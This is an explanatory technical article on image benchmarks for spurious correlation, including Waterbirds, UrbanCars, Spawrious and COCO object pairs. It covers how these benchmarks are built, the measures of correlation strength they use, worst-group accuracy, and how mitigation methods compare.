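# Image benchmarks for spurious correlation, built by controlling which objects appear with which class

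## What a spurious-correlation benchmark is

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It can use anything that separates the classes in those examples, including features that have nothing to do with what the classes mean. If most training photographs of cows show grass, a network can get most of them right by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. A spurious-correlation benchmark reproduces this situation on purpose, by pairing a class with an incidental object or scene in the training images and then testing the classifier on images where the pairing no longer helps.

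*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small three-layer network learned to classify images of stars and moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images that followed this pattern, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, because it had learned to classify them by location instead of shape.

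Developers usually test a classifier on a random part of their images held back from training, which misses this problem because the test images have the same regularities as the training images. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, at least three rules would pass such a test on the star images: reading the shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) and reading the position. Adding more test images of the same kind can't distinguish these rules. Images with randomized sizes would expose a network that counts pixels, and images with randomized positions expose the position rule, which is the one the network learned. The training data also don't mark shape as the intended rule, because people decide that when they define the task.

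### Four groups of cats and dogs

Suppose a model must learn to tell dogs from cats by training on 1,000 photographs of each. Most of the dogs happen to be near a sofa, and most of the cats are not.

| Training images | Sofa | No sofa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Cat | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The label is the class the model must predict, here dog or cat. The attribute is the incidental object or scene, here the sofa. Images with the same label and attribute value form a group, so the table has four groups. The correlation level is the percentage of a class's training images that have the attribute value paired with that class. Here it is 95%, because 95% of the dogs have a sofa and 95% of the cats lack one. The minority groups are the 50 dogs without a sofa and the 50 cats with one, which break the usual pairing.

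Suppose a classifier ignores the animal and answers "dog" whenever it detects a sofa and "cat" otherwise. On a test set with the same proportions as the training set, it is right 95% of the time. On a balanced test set, where the sofa is equally common among dogs and cats and so carries no information about the label, it is right half the time. It is always wrong on the two minority groups. Some benchmarks, such as *Spawrious* (2023), reverse the pairing in the test set. If the pairing here were reversed so that 95% of the cats had the sofa, the same rule would score 5%.

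Few networks are as extreme as the sofa rule. The next table compares it with two other invented classifiers. The first uses only the animal and gets 95% right in every group. The second uses both the animal and the sofa, and gets 99% right where the two clues agree and 60% where they conflict.

| Classifier | Like-for-like test | Balanced test | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa only | 95% | 50% | 0% |
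| Animal only | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Both clues | 97% | 79.5% | 60% |

The last column shows worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The like-for-like test does not distinguish the first two classifiers, and the one that uses both clues scores highest on it. The minority images in that test set would reveal the differences, but they are only 5 in every 100, so they have little effect on the average. At a correlation level of 100%, as with the stars and moons, the test set has no minority images.

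The usual training procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM), has the same tendency. It looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average loss (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) over all n training images, where ℓ is the penalty for the model's answer on image xᵢ with label yᵢ. The formula does not take groups into account. In the example, the two minority groups contribute 100 of the 2,000 terms, so a rule that does worse on them can still have a lower average loss if it does better on the other images.

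Real networks show the pattern in the table's last row. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) used ordinary training for ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Average test accuracy was 97.3%, but worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Training accuracy didn't show this problem, because the network had classified every training image correctly, including those from minority groups. It had fitted the rare images without learning anything from them that applied reliably to new ones.

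A balanced test set also contains enough images of the rare groups to measure accuracy on them. It can still be used to estimate average accuracy for the training set's mix of groups. Sagawa and colleagues do this by computing accuracy for each group and weighting the groups by their share of the training data. For the classifier that uses both clues, this gives 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60%, or 97%. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets, lists the unweighted average separately as "adjusted accuracy".

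"Spurious" and "minority" have less settled meanings in the literature than the example suggests. For Yang and colleagues, a correlation is spurious when it holds in the training data but not in the test data. *Spawrious* reserves the word for a non-causal feature that the classifier treats as part of the class. The first definition suits a benchmark builder better, because the builder can guarantee that it applies before anyone trains a model, while the benchmark is meant to test whether the second applies. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) uses "minority" for every group smaller than the largest, which can include groups that follow the usual pairing. In the cat and dog table, the minority images under this definition are the same ones that break the usual pairing, but in data with unequal classes the two sets often differ.

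### How strong the correlation is

The simplest measure of the correlation is a conditional probability, P(sofa | dog), the chance that a dog picture contains a sofa. The builder sets this number, which here is 950/1,000 = 0.95. How much a classifier can gain by using the sofa depends on the reverse probability, P(dog | sofa). That is also 0.95 here, but only because the classes are the same size. With 4,000 cat pictures instead of 1,000 and the same correlation level, 950 dog pictures and 200 cat pictures would contain sofas, and P(dog | sofa) would drop to 0.83.

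The phi coefficient reduces the whole table to one number. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ = [P(dog, sofa) − P(dog) P(sofa)] / √[P(dog)(1 − P(dog)) P(sofa)(1 − P(sofa))]

For the table, φ is (0.475 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.90. When the two labels are equally common and so are the two attribute values, φ is twice the correlation level minus one, so a level of 80% gives 0.60. Some papers report Cramér's V, which equals the absolute value of φ in a two-by-two table.

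*Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) shows that φ can span the full range from −1 to 1 only when both variables split evenly, and that otherwise it can be small even under perfect dependence. This matters for benchmarks in use, such as CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that researchers use with blond hair as the label and gender as the attribute. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) gives the training counts as 22,880 blond women, 1,387 blond men, 71,629 dark-haired women and 66,874 dark-haired men. For these counts φ is only 0.31, but with the same totals it could not exceed 0.36 even if every blond person were a woman. Cole's coefficient, one of the alternatives that Pohle and colleagues recommend, divides the dependence in the data by the maximum that the totals allow. It is 0.86 for CelebA and 0.90, the same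 as φ, for the cat and dog table.

Mutual information asks how much uncertainty about the label disappears once the attribute is known:

I(Y; A) = Σ P(y, a) log₂ [P(y, a) / (P(y) P(a))]

Y is the label, A is the attribute, and the sum runs over the four groups. Each majority group contributes 0.475 × log₂ 1.9, or about 0.440, and each minority group contributes 0.025 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.083. The total is 0.71 bits. Dog and cat are equally likely, so the label has one bit of uncertainty, and knowing the attribute, here the sofa, removes about 71% of it. At a correlation level of 80%, the total would be only 0.28 bits. Yang and colleagues normalize the mutual information as 2I(Y; A) / (H(Y) + H(A)), where H is the uncertainty in each variable alone, so that 1 means a perfect link. Both uncertainties are one bit here, so the normalized value is also 0.71.

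All of these numbers describe the table, not the pictures. For example, φ is the same whether a sofa fills half the frame or only a sofa leg shows at the edge. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, illustrate this with a thought experiment in which random noise replaces the backgrounds of the bird pictures. The mutual information between label and background annotation stays the same, but a model can no longer exploit the background. If noise replaces the birds instead, the model has to rely on the background. They argue that a benchmark's behaviour depends on how easily a model can learn the attribute and the label, as well as on how often the two occur together.

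### What a builder has to work with

Filling in a four-group table requires knowing what is in each picture, and annotated datasets provide this information at several levels of detail. An image tag records that a sofa is present. A bounding box is a rectangle around the sofa, which gives its rough size and position. A segmentation mask marks the sofa's exact pixels. A scene label names the overall setting, such as a living room or a lake.

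A builder can use masks to cut an object out of one photograph and paste it into another. Waterbirds was made this way, from masked birds and scenes chosen by their labels. Builders can also vary more than the scene. UrbanCars, one of the two benchmarks in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), puts cars in front of an urban or country background and adds a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. Pasting produces composites rather than ordinary photographs, but it lets the builder make as many images of a rare group as the test requires. This is why Sagawa and colleagues could balance the Waterbirds test set but not the CelebA one, where the supply of blond men was fixed.

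The other approach leaves photographs intact and chooses among them. A builder can select by object, using tags or bounding boxes to find dogs with and without a sofa. One benchmark of object pairs from the COCO photograph collection selects images this way. A builder can also select by context, using scene labels or other descriptions of the setting to find dogs indoors and cats outdoors. The images are real, but the chosen object or setting often appears with other features. Dogs on sofas are also indoors, under artificial light and often lying down, and a model that fails on dogs without sofas may have been relying on any of these.

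### Measuring reliance and ranking methods

Researchers use such datasets to test whether a model relies on the attribute and to rank mitigation methods, which are training or retraining procedures meant to reduce that reliance. Bell and colleagues include the second use in their definition of a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric for ranking methods. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) follows the common format, with a table of methods scored by worst-group and average accuracy on four datasets. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, by contrast, applies worst-group accuracy to models that classify by matching pictures with text. These models never train on the benchmark, so a low score cannot come from its training proportions and points instead to what the models learned earlier.

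The same number does not serve both purposes equally well. Reliance on the sofa is the change in accuracy on dogs when the sofa is removed. *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2024) bases its "spuriousness score" on a similar comparison, between a model's accuracy on a class's images with an attribute and without it. (It uses training images, where a network that has memorized everything would show almost no difference.) Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group. If it is 90%, accuracy on dogs with and without sofas can differ by at most 10 points, so a high score limits how large the reliance can be. A low score is much weaker evidence about reliance, because a poor classifier that gets 60% right in every group has a worst-group accuracy of 60% without using the sofa at all.

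CelebA provides a real example. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, ordinary training reached 57.6% accuracy on the worst group. Resampling the training data raised this to 74.1%, although the method had no access to gender and could only balance the two hair colours. Much of the original deficit therefore seems to come from the scarcity of blond faces in general, and anyone who took the 57.6% as a measure of how much the network used gender to guess hair colour would have overestimated it.

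The score also depends on details of training. With ordinary training on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% after 50 passes through the data and 25.0% after a single pass, while average accuracy stayed within a point of 94.7%. This is tolerable for ranking methods, as long as each is tuned with the same care. It is a bigger problem for measuring how much a network relies on the cue, because the result applies to one training run with one stopping point.

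## Pasting objects into chosen scenes, and generating images

The most direct way to control which objects appear with a class is to make the images instead of finding them, either by pasting objects into new scenes or by generating whole images from text descriptions. Both methods can produce combinations that are rare in photographs, such as a pelican in a bamboo forest.

### Building Waterbirds

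Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from two existing collections. CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, contains bird photographs with the species name and a segmentation mask for each bird. Places contains photographs of scenes, sorted into categories such as "ocean". The construction had four steps:

1. They merged the CUB species into two classes. A bird counts as a waterbird if it is a seabird (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin or tern) or if it is on their list of waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot or Pacific loon). Every other species counts as a landbird.
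2. They used the masks to cut each bird out of its original photograph.
3. They chose two Places categories as water backgrounds, ocean and natural lake, and two as land backgrounds, bamboo forest and broadleaf forest.
4. They pasted 95% of the training waterbirds onto water and the other 5% onto land, and did the reverse with the landbirds. In the validation and test sets, they split each class evenly between water and land.

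The "land" backgrounds are all forest, with no fields, deserts or towns, so a network can probably tell land from water by colour and texture. The label is much broader, since an albatross, a puffin and a mallard share few visible features that no landbird has. A network that ignores the background therefore has to learn many kinds of bird. This probably makes the background easier to learn than the label, which matters if Bell and colleagues are right that a benchmark's behaviour depends on how easy each is to learn.

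Waterbirds pastes each cut-out bird onto only one background, so the waterbirds on land are different birds from the waterbirds on water. Pasting each bird onto both would let a builder measure the effect of the background alone. Using different birds matters most in training, where the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 images. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, argue that a minority group with so few samples may not represent the images the model is later used on. They report that existing robust training methods fail when the images within a minority group differ between training and test.

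COCO-on-Places applies the same technique to more classes and correlates them with several backgrounds, instead of a single division into water and land. Faruk Ahmed and colleagues introduced it in 2021, using objects cut out of COCO photographs and pasted onto Places scenes. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (Roburin, Corbière and colleagues, 2022) describes it as having ten kinds of object, although the paper's count of 7,200 training images at 800 per category implies nine.

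The original images were 64 pixels wide and high. Roburin and colleagues found that this resolution badly degraded both the objects and the scenes, so they reran the published code to make a 224-pixel version. At the smaller size, a network might rely on the background partly because it can't make out the object.

### Two cues at once

Waterbirds and COCO-on-Places both tie the class to the background. Ordinary photographs can contain several misleading cues, and a method that removes one might leave the others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars to study this problem (*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, 2023).

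The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Li and colleagues took cars from the Stanford Cars dataset and pasted each one at the centre of a scene from Places. Urban scenes include alleys and crosswalks, and country scenes include forest and field roads. To the right of the car they pasted a second object from LVIS, another annotated image collection. Fireplugs and stop signs are urban objects, and cows and horses are country objects.

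The background matches the class in 95% of each class's training images, and so does the second object. Li and colleagues set the two cues independently within each class, so the shares multiply:

| Share of a class's training images | Usual object | Unusual object |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% |
| Unusual background | 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% |

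Out of every 400 urban cars, 361 have both an urban background and an urban object, 19 have only the wrong background, 19 have only the wrong object, and one has both wrong. If there were only one cue, and it matched the class 95% of the time, 20 of the 400 would have the wrong cue. With a third independent cue of the same strength, one image in 8,000 would have all three wrong. The UrbanCars test set instead contains all eight combinations of car, background and object in equal numbers.

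With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 reached 97.6% accuracy when Li and colleagues weighted the groups by their training shares. Accuracy was 82.3% when only the background was unusual, 86.4% when only the object was, and 28.4% when both were. Guessing would give 50%, so with both cues wrong the model usually followed them rather than the car. The combined drop of 69.2 points is also much larger than the sum of the single-cue drops, 15.3 and 11.2 points. When only one cue is wrong, the other cue and the car itself still point to the right class.

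Li and colleagues then tried several mitigation methods, giving each one information about the background, the object or both. Two of them, group DRO and subsampling, show the pattern well. Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Subsampling discards training images until all the groups defined by the information it was given are the same size. The last three columns give the drop in accuracy, in points, from the third column. A minus sign means a gain.

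| Method | Known cue | Accuracy, training mix | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
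| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

Each method reduced reliance on the cue it targeted and increased reliance on the other one. Subsampling by object was the most extreme case: the object no longer mattered, but the drop caused by an unusual background grew from about 15 points to 60. This is probably because balancing the objects leaves the background as informative as before, so a network that can't lower its loss by using the object relies on the background as the next easy cue.

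Worst-group accuracy would hide this. On images where both cues were wrong, all four methods given information about only one cue did better than ordinary training. Even subsampling by object raised accuracy, from 28.4% to 30.7%. All four would therefore look like improvements if judged on those images alone, so Li and colleagues report the three drops separately.

Using information about both cues solves most of the problem, but subsampling then has to cut every group to the size of the rarest, which is 0.25% of a class. With four groups per class, this keeps only 1% of the training images, and accuracy on the usual mix falls to 71.1%.

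Some methods try to find the groups without any labels for the cues. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first network briefly, treats the images it misclassifies as likely minority images, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. On UrbanCars, the result depends on when the first network stops training. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background on 82.6% of the balanced validation images and the object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were between 71% and 72%. When JTT used a network trained for one pass, the background drop shrank to 8.1 points and the object drop rose to 13.3. With two passes, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3 points, respectively.

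Li and colleagues also count some very small changes as amplification, such as an increase in the background drop from 15.3 to 15.8 points. Their main tables give single values with no measure of spread, so changes of that size may be noise. The increases of 15 to 45 points are much less likely to be. Their own method replaces backgrounds and objects with those of the other class during training and uses a separate output layer for each kind of change. It kept all three drops below 6 points. Using it doesn't require knowing which cue each image contains, but someone has to specify which kinds of cue to change.

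Treating the two cues as independent is also a simplification. In photographs, cows and field roads tend to appear together, so a method that removes one cue might also weaken the other. In *ExMap*, Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024) separated the two cues by making two versions of UrbanCars, one in which only the background is the spurious attribute and one in which only the second object is.

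### Drawing the images from text

With an image generator, a benchmark builder can request any combination of label and attribute in words, without masks or source photographs. *Spawrious* has four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) and six locations (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow), which gives 24 groups. Its developers wrote a text template with slots for fur colour, breed, pose, location and time of day. They filled the slots at random and gave the resulting prompts to Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model. A second model captioned each picture, and the developers kept only those whose captions contained required words such as "dog". The full set has 152,064 images.

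The developers arranged these images into two kinds of benchmark. In the one-to-one kind, each breed is paired with its own location. In the easiest version, most training bulldogs are in a desert, dachshunds in a jungle, labradors on dirt and corgis in snow. These pairings hold for 97% of the images in one half of the training data and 87% in the other, and the remaining dogs of every breed are on a beach. In the test set, every bulldog is on dirt, every dachshund in snow, every labrador in a desert and every corgi in a jungle. None of these test combinations appears in training, whereas the Waterbirds training set includes a few examples of each minority group.

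In the many-to-many kind, two breeds share two locations, and the other two breeds share two different ones. The test set swaps the locations between the pairs. The easiest version looks like this:

| Breed | Dirt | Jungle | Snow | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Training | Training | Test | Test |
| Dachshund | Training | Training | Test | Test |
| Labrador | Test | Test | Training | Training |
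| Corgi | Test | Test | Training | Training |

### Why many-to-many is a different problem

In the one-to-one version, a network that looks only at the location can name the breed in most training images. This doesn't work in the many-to-many version, where dirt only narrows the answer down to bulldog or dachshund, so the network must also learn something about the dogs. It can fit the training data perfectly by using the location to choose the pair of breeds and the dog's appearance to choose between the two. This rule requires telling bulldogs from dachshunds and labradors from corgis, but not bulldogs from corgis, because those two are never in the same place. The rule gets every test image wrong, because the location in the test set always indicates the wrong pair.

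The usual measures of correlation understate the difficulty of the many-to-many version. With four equally common breeds, the label has two bits of uncertainty. Knowing the location removes one bit in the many-to-many version. In the one-to-one version, it removes about 1.84 bits if the two halves of the training data are the same size, because every location except the beach identifies the breed. The phi coefficient between "bulldog" and "dirt" in the many-to-many version is only 0.33, compared with 0.95 between "bulldog" and "desert" in the one-to-one version. The many-to-many correlation is perfect only between the pair of breeds and the pair of locations, so checking one breed against one location at a time does not show how strong it is.

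The many-to-many training data also contain no exceptions to the pairing. In the one-to-one version, all four breeds appear on the beach, so a method can give more weight to these images, where the location doesn't indicate the breed. In the many-to-many version, the groups that appear are all the same size, and reweighting them can't supply the missing combinations, such as a labrador on dirt.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives this as the reason that methods such as group DRO do worse on many-to-many data. In its experiments with ResNet-50, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 3 to 20 points higher than that of ordinary training on all three one-to-one versions. It was 3 to 4 points lower on all three many-to-many versions, a difference small enough to be mostly noise. The original *Spawrious* results fit this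 pattern less well, since group DRO beat ordinary training by 8 points on one of the many-to-many versions.

Many-to-many data aren't always harder. In the original experiments, ordinary training of ResNet-50 reached these test accuracies:

| Pairing | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Many-to-many | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |

All methods scored 98% to 99% on new images that followed the training pairing. The three many-to-many versions have the same structure and correlation strength, yet accuracy differs by 31 points depending on which breeds and locations are paired. The developers chose the difficulty levels by how well an ordinary classifier did, and they say they have no theoretical explanation for the differences.

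The difficulty levels aren't consistent across studies either. With the same type of network, Roder and Schweighofer got 93.3%, 80.8% and 87.9% on the easy, medium and hard one-to-one versions, so the medium version was the hardest. They also found that the *Spawrious* paper and its code differ in which many-to-many arrangement they assign to each level. Comparing many-to-many scores from different papers therefore requires checking which pairings each paper used.

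Spurious Vehicles, which Roder and Schweighofer released in June 2026, uses the same many-to-many structure with different objects. It has four types of vehicle (sedan, minivan, SUV and pickup truck) and four settings (urban, highway, rural and off-road). They used FLUX.1-schnell to generate 256 images for each of the 16 groups, 4,096 in all. They used half for training and validation and half for testing. Their prompts fixed the framing and viewing angle as well as the vehicle and setting.

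Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 37.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 9.5%, where random guessing would give 25%. Group DRO did no better, with 36.9% and 4.8%. Roder and Schweighofer's own method, AutoBackSwap, cuts the vehicles out of the training images and pastes them onto other backgrounds. It reached 95.3% and 87.2%.

Since one method reached 95%, the vehicles must be recognizable and the labels mostly right, so ordinary training probably failed because of the pairing and not because of poor images. The comparison between methods is less informative because swapping backgrounds creates the combinations missing from training, which methods that only reweight existing images can't do. The dataset also comes from the same paper as the background-swapping method and contains exactly the kind of cue that method removes.

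### What pasting does to a picture

A pasted object usually has an unnatural outline, such as a hard edge or a rim of its old background, and it may be lit from the wrong direction. In Waterbirds, the birds in both classes were cut out in the same way, so the edge alone should be of little use for predicting the label. The edge might still make the bird easier to find than in a real photograph, and the benchmark would then understate how much a network relies on backgrounds in real photographs.

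AutoBackSwap provides some indirect evidence about rough cut-outs. It divides each image into a 16 by 16 grid and cuts out whole squares, so the birds have jagged outlines. Networks trained on these images still reached 93.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training. Roder and Schweighofer also varied the cut-outs. Including extra background around the bird made little difference, but leaving out parts of the bird reduced accuracy sharply. Filling the hole left by the bird with scrambled pixels, instead of a realistic reconstruction, lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Networks seem to tolerate rough edges as long as the object is complete. The test images were also composites, so these results may not carry over to photographs.

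Size has a larger effect. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut objects out of ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and pasted them at three sizes into images 224 pixels wide. Some went back onto their own background, with the gap filled in, and others onto a randomly chosen one. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs got 76.1% right on the original images. With the pasted object at the centre, it scored as follows:

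| Object width | Share of the image | Own background | Random background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 6% | 38.6% | 8.7% | 29.9 points |
| 84 pixels | 14% | 56.5% | 28.4% | 28.0 points |
| 112 pixels | 25% | 65.9% | 46.6% | 19.3 points |

The network is the same in every row, but changing the background lowers accuracy by 30 points for the smallest objects and 19 for the largest. A benchmark builder who pastes objects at a smaller size will therefore find more reliance on the background, even if the group table stays the same. Pasting and shrinking also lower accuracy when the background is right. Even for the largest objects on their own backgrounds, accuracy was 10 points lower than on the original photographs.

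The effect of position depends on the model. Moving the object to the top right corner reduced this network's accuracy by at most 6 points. For a ResNet-50 trained with more data augmentation (random changes to the training images), the same move reduced accuracy on medium-sized objects against random backgrounds from 33.3% to 20.0%. Neither network had trained on composites. Networks trained on Waterbirds or UrbanCars can adapt to the way those images look, so they may lose less accuracy. They may also learn the layout. The second object in UrbanCars is always to the right of the car, which could make it easier to use as a cue than a cow that could be anywhere in a real photograph.

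Fatima and colleagues tried to cut out objects with an automatic segmentation model, but some masks were too poor, so they used rectangular bounding boxes instead. Each box also includes some of the original background around the object. Their "random background" images therefore still contain a little of the old background, and the differences in the table may be smaller than they would be with accurate masks.

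### Generator artefacts and wrong labels

Generated images avoid the cut edges of pasted ones, because the generator draws the dog and the snow together. But the builder controls only the prompt, so the generator might draw a bulldog with thicker fur, or further away, in the snow than on a beach. The group table wouldn't record this difference, and a drop in accuracy could come from the changed dog as well as the changed background. Pasting doesn't have this problem, since a cut-out bird looks the same in a forest as on a lake. Such effects might partly explain the large differences between *Spawrious* versions with the same structure, although nobody has shown this.

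The generator can also leave out part of what a prompt describes. Some pictures generated for *Spawrious* had no dog, so its developers added the caption filter. Checking for the word "dog" doesn't confirm the breed, but Roder and Schweighofer's experiments provide two rough checks on the images. A segmentation model found a dog in more than 99.9% of them. The predictions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and wasn't trained on *Spawrious*, matched the breed labels on 92% to 97% of the test images, depending on the version. Agreement this high would be unlikely if labelling errors were frequent, unless CLIP and the generator confuse the same breeds.

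In Waterbirds, a bird counts as a waterbird if its species is on a list and as a landbird otherwise, so a kingfisher is a landbird even though it catches fish. A program that applies such a list by searching species names for "tern" will also match the Western Meadowlark, a grassland songbird, because "Western" contains those letters.

Mistakes of this kind lower worst-group accuracy much more than average accuracy. Suppose that 10% of the images labelled "waterbird" show landbirds. A classifier that recognizes every bird correctly would then score 90% on waterbirds against land, and greater robustness to backgrounds could not raise that score. Its average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set, would fall by only about 2 points, because fewer than a quarter of the birds are waterbirds. A network trained on Waterbirds could recover part of this loss by learning the wrong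 label for a whole species from the same mistake in its training data, but a model such as CLIP, tested without that training, could not learn these wrong labels.

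## Selecting photographs by the objects they contain

Ordinary photographs have no pasted edges or generator artefacts, and a builder with enough of them can fill the four groups just by choosing which ones to use. But the collection must already contain enough photographs of every combination of label and attribute. Its annotations must also be right about which objects are in each picture and which are missing.

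In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) built a benchmark this way from COCO photographs, which are annotated for 80 kinds of object. They used it to compare their own mitigation method, SPIRE, with five earlier ones.

### The COCO object pairs

The model's task is to say whether a photograph contains a particular object, which Plumb and colleagues call Main. The attribute is the presence of a second object, which they call Spurious. Together these give four groups, and other objects may appear in any of them:

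| | Spurious present | Spurious absent |
|---|---|---|
| Main present | Both | Just Main |
| Main absent | Just Spurious | Neither |

The construction had four steps:

1. The annotations for COCO's official test images aren't public, so they used the validation images for testing and set aside a tenth of the training images for validation.
2. They looked for pairs of objects with at least 100 test images in each of the four groups. Only 13 pairs qualified, out of the 3,160 that 80 categories can form.
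3. For each pair, they drew a series of training sets of 2,000 images. In every set, half the images contain Main and half contain Spurious, so P(Main) = P(Spurious) = 0.5.
4. Within each series, they varied p = P(Main | Spurious), the share of images with Spurious that also contain Main, from 0.025 to 0.975.

These conditions fix the size of every group. Half of the images contain Spurious, and a share p of those contain Main, so Both makes up 0.5p of the training set and Just Spurious makes up 0.5(1 − p). Half of the images contain Main, and Both accounts for 0.5p of the total, which leaves 0.5(1 − p) for Just Main. The four shares add up to 1, so the share of Neither is 0.5p. With 2,000 images, the groups have these sizes:

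| p | Both | Just Main | Just Spurious | Neither | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | 975 | 25 | 25 | 975 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 950 | 50 | 50 | 950 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 950 | 950 | 50 | −0.90 |
| 0.025 | 25 | 975 | 975 | 25 | −0.95 |

The row for p = 0.95 has the same counts as the table of dogs and sofas, and p again equals the correlation level.

When p is below 0.5, the presence of the second object is evidence that the first is absent, and a network would have to learn this to use the correlation. Waterbirds has no real equivalent, because swapping water and land would only exchange one background for another.

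Keeping both objects at 50% avoids the shortage of one class that affects CelebA, but the number of Just Main images still falls from 500 to 25 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.975. A network might then do badly on these images because it has seen too few examples of Main in those surroundings, even if it doesn't use Spurious as a cue.

### Balanced accuracy and the two gaps

Plumb and colleagues measure accuracy on each group separately, using only unedited photographs. Balanced accuracy is the accuracy a model would have if Spurious appeared in half of the images with Main and in half of those without it. In this benchmark it is the plain average of the four group accuracies. (In other machine learning papers, "balanced accuracy" usually means the average over classes, without regard to any attribute.)

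They also compute two differences:

Recall gap = accuracy on Both − accuracy on Just Main

Hallucination gap = accuracy on Neither − accuracy on Just Spurious

The recall gap measures how much more often the model finds Main when Spurious is also there. The hallucination gap measures how much more often it wrongly reports Main when Spurious is there. Three invented classifiers show how the measures behave:

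| Classifier | Both | Just Main | Just Spurious | Neither | Balanced accuracy | Recall gap | Hallucination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only for Spurious | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Uses both objects | 95% | 70% | 84% | 97% | 86.5% | 25 | 13 |
| Equally poor with and without Spurious | 70% | 70% | 84% | 84% | 77% | 0 | 0 |

The third classifier has no gaps, but it is worse than the second on two groups and better on none. Plumb and colleagues use a similar case to explain why a mitigation method can shrink the gaps and still lower balanced accuracy. The gaps are therefore useful only alongside balanced accuracy.

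A small gap can still matter if the group it affects is large. When Plumb and colleagues trained a network on all of COCO, its hallucination gap for tennis rackets and people was only 0.5 points, but about 40% of its errors on rackets came from images with a person and no racket. With a negative correlation, both gaps usually fall below zero, because the presence of Spurious makes the model less likely to predict Main.

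### The five rejected pairs

Setting p doesn't guarantee that a network will use the attribute. For 5 of the 13 pairs, balanced accuracy fell little or not at all as p approached 1. At p = 0.975, knowing whether Spurious is present removes about 83% of the uncertainty about Main, yet the networks seem to have relied little on it, possibly because Main was easy enough to recognize. Plumb and colleagues dropped these pairs and compared the methods on the other eight, where balanced accuracy fell further as p moved towards either 0 or 1.

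This filter makes sense for comparing mitigation methods, because including five pairs with no reliance to reduce would make the methods look more alike.

Keeping only the pairs that showed a shortcut limits what the benchmark can show about networks in general. The eight remaining pairs can't be used to estimate how often a strong correlation leads to a shortcut, and their average loss overstates the loss over all the pairs. For example, if balanced accuracy fell by an average of 16 points in the eight accepted pairs and 1 point in the five rejected ones, the average over all 13 would be about 10 points. The proportion of pairs that passed, 8 of 13, is better evidence of how often shortcuts occur, although 13 is a small number and requiring 100 test images per group favours common objects.

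The selection also depends on the network. Plumb and colleagues used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, pretrained on other images and then fine-tuned. A different network might rely on the second object in a rejected pair or ignore it in an accepted one, so anyone using the benchmark with a new network should repeat the check. They required a significant drop in balanced accuracy at both ends of the range, but gave no numerical threshold, and they rejected the five pairs for their results near p = 1. Some of those pairs may still have shown reliance near p = 0 and been useful for testing negative correlations.

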